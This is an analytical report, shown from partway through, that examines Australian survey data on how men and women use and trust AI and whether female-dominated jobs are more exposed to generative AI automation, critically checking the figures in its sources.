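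Other findings from the white paper lost that qualification as people repeated them. Mediaweek reports that six in ten people aged 18 to 24 use AI at least weekly "for product research", but Marketing-Interactive's *Australian consumers split on AI trust despite widespread use* reports only that six in ten "use AI weekly". The press summaries report that three in four Australians use AI to research or compare purchases, but Bench Media's own chief executive, Gold (2025), writes in *AI fatigue is real* that three in four use it "in daily life", most often for purchases.

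Bench Media's percentages are also high. If women made up half the sample, about 47% of respondents used AI every week. In the ANU survey, only about 25% of all adults used it weekly for any purpose in October 2025, the same month Gold described the Bench Media study as the agency's latest. Either Bench Media's respondents were unusually keen on AI, or the percentages cover only people who already use it.

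The articles don't give the sample size or the wording of the question. If at least 380 people took part, which is likely for a national study, chance alone could not easily produce a ten-point gap. So women may well use AI more often than men when they shop, but the figure isn't good evidence that they use it more often overall.

### Paying for AI, and what people do with it

Paying for a subscription is a reasonable sign of heavy use, but the available payment figures aren't broken down by sex either. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, reports that 13.6% of generative AI users pay. The Australian Digital Inclusion Index (2025) gives 13.7%, but as a share of Australians rather than of users. A share of users is more believable, because only 45.6% of Australians had recently used generative AI in the Index's data, and 13.7% of all Australians paying would mean that 30% of users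 pay. If the figure refers to users, about 6% of adults pay.

Bank records don't depend on what people remember or admit. Westpac (2026) counted more than 150,000 retail customers with at least one AI subscription in March 2026, up from about 11,000 three years earlier. They spent an average of $37 a month. The bank split them by generation, and Millennials were the largest group. A split by sex would be useful, although couples who share an account would make it less accurate. Retail customers' card payments also exclude subscriptions that employers buy.

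Occupation doesn't clearly predict whether men or women use AI more at work. According to auDA's *Digital Lives of Australians 2026 Report* (2026), 52% of office workers use AI for their work at least occasionally, compared with 17% of manual workers. Most manual workers are men, so this should raise women's use relative to men's. But in the ANU survey, 59.3% of technicians and trades workers had used generative AI, compared with 49.3% of clerical and administrative workers, most of whom are women. The samples for individual occupations were small, and Herrington and colleagues counted use anywhere, not only at work.

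The best Australian data on tasks again combine men and women. Herrington and colleagues found that looking up information was the most common use by a wide margin. Among users who do each task at work, as students or while looking for work, about 85% use AI at least sometimes to find facts and 42% use it for programming. At home, 82% use it to find information and 51% to make graphics.

These figures limit how different men's and women's use can be. Looking things up is much more common than the tasks that clearly lean towards one sex, such as programming for men or perhaps design for women, so most male users and most female users must do it. The choice of Magic Studio or Claude suggests some difference in less common uses, but it doesn't show whether men and women who use ChatGPT ask it for different things.

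### Women are more sceptical

The table combines three surveys. A positive gap means that more men than women gave the answer.

| | Survey | Men | Women | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know a lot or a fair amount about AI | Minderoo, Jan 2026 | 49% | 30% | +19 |
| Interested in emerging technology | ANU, Oct 2025 | 61.5% | 44.2% | +17 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | Minderoo, Jan 2026 | 40% | 27% | +13 |
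| AI's answers are mostly or highly reliable | Minderoo, Jan 2026 | 66% | 54% | +12 |
| At least a moderate understanding of generative AI | ANU, Oct 2025 | 34.3% | 27.8% | +7 |
| AI could cause human extinction within 20 years | Roy Morgan, Oct 2025 | 26% | 24% | +2 |
| Concerned about generative AI in politics | ANU, Oct 2025 | 78.1% | 80.7% | −3 |
| Worry about losing critical thinking skills limits use | ANU, Oct 2025 | 51.4% | 56.1% | −5 |
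| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | Minderoo, Jan 2026 | 43% | 49% | −6 |
| AI is moving too fast | Minderoo, Jan 2026 | 59% | 66% | −7 |
| AI creates more problems than it solves overall | Roy Morgan, Oct 2025 | 61% | 69% | −8 |
| AI creates more problems than it solves for me personally | Roy Morgan, Oct 2025 | 55% | 66% | −11 |

The first row contains a mistake. If 49% of men and 30% of women said they knew a lot or a fair amount, the figure for all adults would be about 39%, but it is 43% in the Safe AI Campaign's chart. The poll's other figures for men and women do match its totals. If the men's figure is right, the women's should be about 37%, a gap of 12 points. If the women's figure is right, the men's should be about 56%, a gap of 26 points. Men claim more knowledge in both cases, but the 19-point gap between the published figures isn't reliable.

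The rest of the Minderoo poll shows a wider gap between women and men on AI's benefits than on its dangers. Women were 13 points less likely than men to say the benefits outweigh the risks, and six points more likely to say the risks outweigh the benefits. The six-point gap is only a little outside the margin of error of roughly ±4.4 points. The remaining respondents, 24% of women and 17% of men, were unsure.

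The Roy Morgan figures come from a text-message poll the company conducted on 2–4 October 2025 and reported in *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025). Of the 3,543 respondents, 1,413 answered the personal version. Half of the sample had to agree or disagree that AI "creates more problems than it solves", and the other half that it "solves more problems than it creates". Using both wordings is a sensible precaution, because some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. However, people with no opinion still had to pick a side.

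Both sexes were less negative when they thought about themselves instead of about AI overall, with men's figure falling by six points and women's by three. The gap therefore looks wider on the personal question, but with a margin of about ±5 points there, the widening could be chance. (Michele Levine's comment in the release puts the personal figure for all Australians at 69%. The release's own data put it at 61%.)

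YouGov's *45% of Australians say AI-generated ads* (2026), a survey of 1,046 adults, also found that men generally responded more positively than women to advertisements made with AI.

### Does interest in technology explain the difference?

Women in the ANU survey viewed generative AI less positively than men did, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for interest in technology.

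Herrington and colleagues used an ordered probit model, which places the five possible answers, from very negative to very positive, along one underlying scale and estimates how far each trait moves a person up or down it. In the first version, being a woman was associated with a more negative view of generative AI. When the researchers added interest in emerging technology, the effect of gender was no longer statistically significant. Men and women who were equally interested in technology had similar views.

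A simplified example shows what this means for the population. Suppose that 52% of people who are interested in technology view generative AI positively, and 18% of everybody else, with no difference between men and women in either group. With the interest levels the survey found, the positive share would be

- men: 61.5% × 52% + 38.5% × 18% = 39%
- women: 44.2% × 52% + 55.8% × 18% = 33%.

In this example, gender makes no difference among people with the same level of interest, but women are six points less positive overall because fewer of them are interested. (The 52% and 18% are invented, but chosen to give the 36% positive share that the survey found for all adults.) So gender could still affect attitudes through interest, though the result doesn't explain why fewer women are interested. School subjects, jobs, and the way companies market technology could all contribute.

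The wording of the interest question also weakens the result. It asked about "emerging technology, for example generative AI, quantum computing, autonomous vehicles, biotechnology", so a woman who dislikes generative AI may say she isn't interested for that reason. Controlling for her answer then removes part of the attitude that the model is supposed to explain. An effect that isn't statistically significant may still exist but be too small to detect with 3,577 respondents.

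### Why might women be more cautious?

Women's caution about AI looks more like doubt that it is worth the trouble than a greater fear of catastrophe. Men and women gave nearly the same answer to Roy Morgan's question about human extinction, and they barely differed on AI in politics. They differed more on whether AI is reliable, beneficial and useful to them. In the Minderoo poll, however, women were more likely than men to express concern across 17 risks, including cybercrime, job losses and children's development.

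A lack of training is another possible explanation. Herrington and colleagues found that 57.0% of Australians agreed that a lack of training or skills limits their use of generative AI, and women and older people were more likely to agree. In the Canadian survey, 52% of men but only 36% of women felt confident using AI tools. That 16-point gap is more than twice the gap in whether Canadians had used AI at all, which means that many women use AI without feeling confident with it.

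These surveys don't test how well anybody uses AI, though, and confidence may not match skill. If women underrate their skill or men overrate theirs, a course in writing prompts could leave the confidence gap unchanged. The Danish experiment described earlier didn't change how much workers used ChatGPT, but that is a weaker reason to doubt that training would help, because the workers received only information about time savings.

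Privacy is the most common of the possible limits on AI use that the ANU researchers listed. Concern about personal data limits use for 65.8% of Australians, and women and older people were again more likely to agree that it does. Telsyte found that only 35% of Australians trust technology companies to use their data responsibly.

If privacy concerns and a lack of training held women back more than men, fewer women than men should use generative AI, but the same ANU survey found no association between gender and use. These barriers may affect how much people use AI, or what they tell it, without stopping them from using it. A woman who won't discuss her health or finances with a chatbot may still ask it to shorten an email. Alternatively, women may be more willing than men to agree that something limits them. Data on how often men and women use AI would help to distinguish these explanations.

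Some women may also expect others to judge them for using AI. Among Canadians who use AI in their jobs, 46% of women and 40% of men worried that this would have negative consequences. Lean In reports that women get less recognition than men for using AI and less support from their managers, and are more likely to fear that they will lose their jobs as a result of using it. If employers do treat women this way, caution is reasonable. But recognition and support are partly a matter of perception, and people who use AI less often may get less credit because they have less to show for it. Monday Girl and Lean In both focus on women's careers, which probably affects what they choose to study.

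Fear of judgement could also distort the surveys. *Australian workers embrace AI, but hide it at work* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes research by the company Employment Hero in which many Australian workers were reluctant to admit using AI. If women are more reluctant than men, surveys will underestimate their use more, at least at work. Anonymous questionnaires should reduce this problem, but door-to-door interviews could make it worse.

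All of this evidence is self-reported. To separate the causes, researchers would have to change one at a time. For example, they could give randomly chosen workers training, or a guarantee that their employer can't see what they type, and then compare how much the men and women in each group use AI.

### Using AI without trusting it

Many Australians use AI despite thinking poorly of it. In Roy Morgan's October poll, 66% of women said AI creates more problems than it solves for them personally. A few months later, about 57% of women used it in an average four weeks. If opinions stayed the same, at least 23% of women must have been in both groups, since the two percentages add up to 123%. The same calculation gives at least 14% for men. These are rough minimums from two different samples, and the real overlaps are probably larger.

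Other research also finds that some people use AI despite having doubts about it. In the Minderoo poll, 34% of people who use AI said its risks outweigh its benefits, and 52% said it was moving too fast. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that half of Australians used AI regularly and 65% expected benefits from it, but trust was low. When the ANU researchers asked users to describe their relationship with generative AI, one called it "an unpleasant necessity these days" and eight called it an enemy.

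People can reasonably use AI without trusting it. Trust matters little when somebody wants a dinner idea or a first draft they will rewrite, and auDA found in interviews that users often check the answers. Some people have little choice, because their employer or course expects them to use AI. People can also find AI useful and still think it is bad for the country.

Use and trust may once have been more closely linked. Women Love Tech's *Adoption of generative AI surges in Australia but women remain wary* reports on a Salesforce survey of office workers, in which 70% of men and 43% of women trusted generative AI, and 61% of men and 40% of women were using or experimenting with it. The article is undated, but the 21-point gap in use suggests that the survey dates from the early years of ChatGPT. Since then the gap in use seems to have nearly closed, while a gap in trust remains, though the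 surveys differ too much to show whether it has narrowed.

People who use AI more often do trust it more. *The AI Trust Index* (Nuttall, 2025) gives Australians who have never used generative AI a trust score of 37 out of 100, and daily users 70. In auDA's survey, 53% of people who use AI at least occasionally had become more positive about it over the past year, compared with 12% of those who rarely or never use it. If use builds trust, women's lower trust could be a sign that they use AI less often than men. But trust could equally lead people to use AI more, in which case women's lower trust might have some other cause.

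Equal numbers of male and female users don't show whether the women who use AI trust it less than the men who do. In the Minderoo poll, 83% of users considered AI's answers reliable, which implies that about 28% of non-users did. The overall share was 12 points higher among men than among women, and men's slightly higher usage rate accounts for only about one point of that gap. The rest could come entirely from users, in which case about 92% of male users and 74% of female users consider the answers reliable. Alternatively, male and female users could trust AI equally, and the rest of the gap could come entirely from non-users, in which case 41% of male non-users and 15% of female non-users would consider the answers reliable.

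## Why does the gender split matter for jobs?

Women hold many of the Australian jobs that generative AI could most easily automate, such as payroll clerk. If they also used AI less than men, they could bear more of the disruption and get less of the benefit. Roy Morgan's even split suggests that women aren't staying away from the technology, which eases the worry that they will miss out on the benefit. But women who use AI may still hold jobs that it could automate.

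The argument also assumes that using AI makes a worker better off, and there is much less evidence for that than for the claim about women's jobs.

### How to score a job's exposure

Exposure is the degree to which generative AI could do or assist with an occupation's tasks. Automation means AI does a task instead of a person. Assistance, which economists call augmentation, means a person still does the task, but faster or better with AI's help. The same software can do both. For example, a clinic could use a chatbot to answer patients' messages instead of the receptionist, or the receptionist could use it to draft letters.

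Australia's main exposure scores come from Jobs and Skills Australia's *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025). The agency took the official list of tasks for each occupation and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score every task from 0 to 1, once for automation and once for augmentation. For example, a child care centre manager's task of complying with government requirements scored 0.3 for automation and 0.7 for augmentation. An occupation's score is the simple average across its tasks.

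A plain average gives every task equal weight, which can be misleading. Suppose a surgeon has five tasks, and AI could greatly assist with operating (0.9) but hardly at all with the other four (0.1 each). The average is only 0.26, although AI would transform the most important part of the job. Jobs and Skills Australia acknowledges this problem, and it also tried weighting tasks by the time they take, which made little difference overall.

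The automation scores run from 0.10 to 0.81. They assume that employers use the technology to its full potential, and they ignore whether customers would rather deal with a person, so a score of 0.81 doesn't mean that AI will take over 81% of the job. The scores also come from a single language model that rated what language models can do, and OpenAI has replaced that model several times since. Newer models would probably score higher on most tasks, but this would affect comparisons between occupations only if some occupations' scores rose more than others.

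### What the scores show about women

Jobs and Skills Australia found that women are, on average, more exposed than men to both automation and augmentation. About 62% of women and 46% of men work in occupations with higher potential for augmentation. This "higher" category is broad and includes nurses and primary school teachers, whose potential the agency elsewhere rates as medium.

These figures suggest that women have more to gain from AI at work, provided they use it. If the usage rates implied by Roy Morgan's data (59% of men and 57% of women) applied in every occupation, about 35% of working women would both use AI and have a job it could assist, compared with 27% of working men. Women's usage rate would have to fall to about 44% for the two shares to be equal. But Roy Morgan's rates include use at home, so this calculation shows only how much the mix of jobs matters.

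The automation risk is concentrated in office work. The ten most common occupations for women employ 29% of female workers. The agency rates only one of them, general clerks, as high for automation and one, receptionists, as medium. Together these two employ about 6% of working women. The agency rates the other eight, which include sales assistants, nurses, carers and teachers, as low or very low. Those eight employ 23%.

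The Conversation's *Three charts that show how female-dominated jobs are actually the most exposed* (2026) uses the same scores. Of the 20 occupations most exposed to automation, 15 are female-dominated, including secretaries, bookkeepers and payroll clerks. Only one, financial dealers, is male-dominated. Of the 20 least exposed, 17 are male-dominated.

That looks far more lopsided than the government's figure, which is that women are 56% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Both are correct, but the government's figure covers about 70 occupations rather than 20, including many with a mix of men and women. Women's Agenda's *AI could unwind our women's workforce participation rate* gives the female share in the ten largest, which ranges from 95% of receptionists and 84% of general clerks to 52% of accountants and 17% of software programmers. The Conversation also counts occupations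 rather than people, so a small occupation such as keyboard operators has the same weight as a large one.

The result also depends on the definition of AI. In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found that men and women face roughly the same exposure to AI overall, and that men more often hold jobs at high risk of automation from all technologies combined. Cerquitelli (2026), in *When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?*, found that female-dominated occupations are more exposed to language models, while male-dominated ones are more exposed to AI in general. Women's greater exposure therefore applies to chatbots and similar tools, the technology Roy Morgan's survey covers, and might not extend to other technologies such as self-driving trucks.

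### Has AI reduced employment in exposed jobs?

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) looked for signs that it had. DEWR's *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), published in July, tracks employment in 355 occupations from February 2015 to February 2026 and compares the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The department ranked the occupations by automation score and split them into five groups.

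| | Least exposed fifth | Most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Employment growth, Nov 2022 to Feb 2026 | 9.5% | 5.6% |
| Women's share of workers | 30.5% | 56.3% |
| Share of all employed women who work there | 12% | 32% |
| Share of all employed men who work there | 26% | 23% |

The last two rows are calculated from the department's figures. Women are about 1.4 times as likely as men to work in the most exposed occupations. The gap is larger in the least exposed occupations, such as construction trades and truck driving, where men are twice as likely as women to work.

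Employment in the most exposed occupations still grew, but more slowly than in the least exposed ones. If it had grown as fast, about 1.2% more women and 0.8% more men would have had jobs in February 2026, assuming that both sexes shared equally in the extra growth. These figures are upper limits on how much the slower growth could have reduced their employment, and AI may have caused little of that reduction. Routine office work was declining long before ChatGPT, and the most exposed group's share of all jobs had been shrinking since at least 2015.

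To separate AI from older trends, the department used a statistical model to test whether the link between exposure and employment growth changed after November 2022. It found a small negative change of about 0.14% per quarter for an occupation one standard deviation above average exposure. Over the 13 quarters to February 2026 this adds up to

13 × 0.14% ≈ 1.8%,

with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.3% to 3.4%. This is a shortfall against the earlier trend, not a fall in the number of jobs.

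The result is fragile. When the department replaced the Australian scores with an American measure of exposure, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. With a measure based on how people actually use Claude, it practically disappeared. Leaving out the pandemic years also made the effect statistically insignificant. But the link was more clearly negative in recent quarters than just after ChatGPT's release, as one would expect if employers take time to adopt AI.

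DEWR concluded there was no evidence of broad upheaval or large-scale job loss caused by AI, though it found enough weakness in exposed occupations to keep watching them. It also reported that women and graduates are overrepresented in those occupations. Johnstone's *Australian government report warns women and graduates most at risk* presented the same study under a headline about who is most likely to lose their job, but the department made no forecasts and didn't estimate anybody's risk of losing a job.

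It also did not measure employment growth separately for men and women, which could matter because the most exposed fifth is a mixed group. It includes software programmers, whose number rose by 25%, or about 40,000, after November 2022. Without them, employment in the group grew by about 4.7% instead of 5.6%. More than four in five programmers are men, so the average probably makes the prospects of the women in the group look better than they are.

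Job advertisements are another possible early sign. The Conversation reports that vacancies for bookkeepers and personal assistants were about 22% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, and those for general clerks about 9% lower, while total vacancies fell by only 1.7%. Vacancies for electricians rose by 14.3%. These figures cover a few selected occupations over a single year, and a building boom would help electricians regardless of AI. The department's model, which covers all occupations up to February, found no negative shift in advertisements after ChatGPT's release. But the June figures are newer, and the fall for bookkeepers is too large to dismiss.

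### American data on men's and women's jobs

The Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026) compares US employment by sex in 2017–19 with that in January 2023 to June 2026, using an AI exposure scale from 0 to 3.5. At the top of the scale, men's employment grew by an estimated 17.8% and women's by 0.5%. At the bottom, men's employment fell by 4.9% and women's hardly changed.

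If AI were simply destroying exposed jobs, men's employment shouldn't have grown fastest in the most exposed occupations. The losses appear only among women without a four-year degree. Adkins (2026), in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*, gives the estimated change in employment for each extra point of exposure:

| Education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
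| Some college | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Four-year degree or more | +0.8% | +0.7% |

Neither figure in the last row is statistically significant. Women without degrees often work in highly exposed jobs, such as secretary, receptionist and customer service representative. Few men without degrees hold highly exposed jobs, so the men's gains apply to a small group. The analysis doesn't show that AI caused any of these changes.

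In payroll records for 4.6 million American workers, however, young women's job growth lagged young men's by about the same amount whether or not AI could do much of the work (Fortune, 2026). If AI were causing the lag, it should have been wider in jobs where AI could do much of the work. The two findings can both be true, since Pew's covers workers of all ages and comes mostly from those without degrees, but together they are weak evidence that AI is to blame.

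An earlier study of the same payroll source, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), supports the distinction between automation and assistance. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other jobs, while experienced workers' employment held steady. The changes were concentrated where AI automates work. Other researchers attribute the decline to working from home, which may make employers less willing to hire beginners. Australia has had no similar slump. Employment of people aged 20 to 24 there has grown slightly faster than that of older workers since ChatGPT's release.

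### Does using AI protect a worker?

Many people assume that the gender split matters for jobs. Business & Finance argues that women need AI skills to avoid being among the first to lose their jobs to AI, and cites the consultancy PwC's finding that workers with such skills earn 56% more. But people who acquire AI skills may differ from their colleagues in other ways that raise their pay. Rembrand Koning, one of the researchers behind the worldwide review of gender gaps, advises women to treat AI as a tool, not a threat, according to Fortune (2025). That may be good advice, but it doesn't show that people who follow it are more likely to keep their jobs.

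If all ten clerks in an office start using AI and it saves each of them a fifth of their time, eight can do the work of ten. The employer may then cut two jobs, even though everybody uses the technology. But if the lower cost attracts 25% more work, all ten keep their jobs. The number of jobs depends on demand for the clerks' work, which they can't control by using AI more.

Skill with AI could still affect which two clerks lose their jobs. In an occupation that men and women share, such as accounting, a skill gap between them could shift jobs from one sex to the other. It would make little difference among receptionists, because 95% of them are women and nearly all the jobs lost would be women's, however well they use AI.

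Whether displaced workers can find other work may matter more. CBS News' *AI poses bigger threat in jobs with more women, study finds* reports that about 70% of American workers in exposed roles could probably move to a job with similar pay. They typically work in fields such as marketing, finance and science, not clerical jobs. Jobs and Skills Australia found that 85% of women and 81% of men work in occupations that are relatively easy to move out of. But the agency grouped these occupations by their potential for augmentation, not automation, so the figures don't show how easily a clerk could move.

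Even if men and women used AI equally at work, which the Australian data don't establish, they might not be rewarded equally. *When AI Met Gender*, by Seo and Chung, argues that women who use AI are penalised because others judge them less competent. Widespread use doesn't seem to make workers feel secure, either. *Women at more risk of AI disruption at work* (Page, 2026) reports on a survey of industries covered by the Australian Services Union, whose members are mostly women. Use of AI at work reached 78.5% in 2026, yet 43% of workers thought AI could make their job redundant within ten years, and only 32.5% of workplaces offered any training. The union is campaigning for more training and consultation, so it has an interest in these results.

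Roy Morgan's count of users can't show whether using AI protects anyone's job. It doesn't distinguish light from heavy use, and the published figures don't break down AI use by sex and occupation together or follow the same people over time. AI users are more likely than other Australians to work full-time, but that could be because full-time jobs lead people to use AI, not because AI helps them keep their jobs. The 6.7 million women in Roy Morgan's total would include a clerk who lost her job to AI and then used ChatGPT to write job applications.
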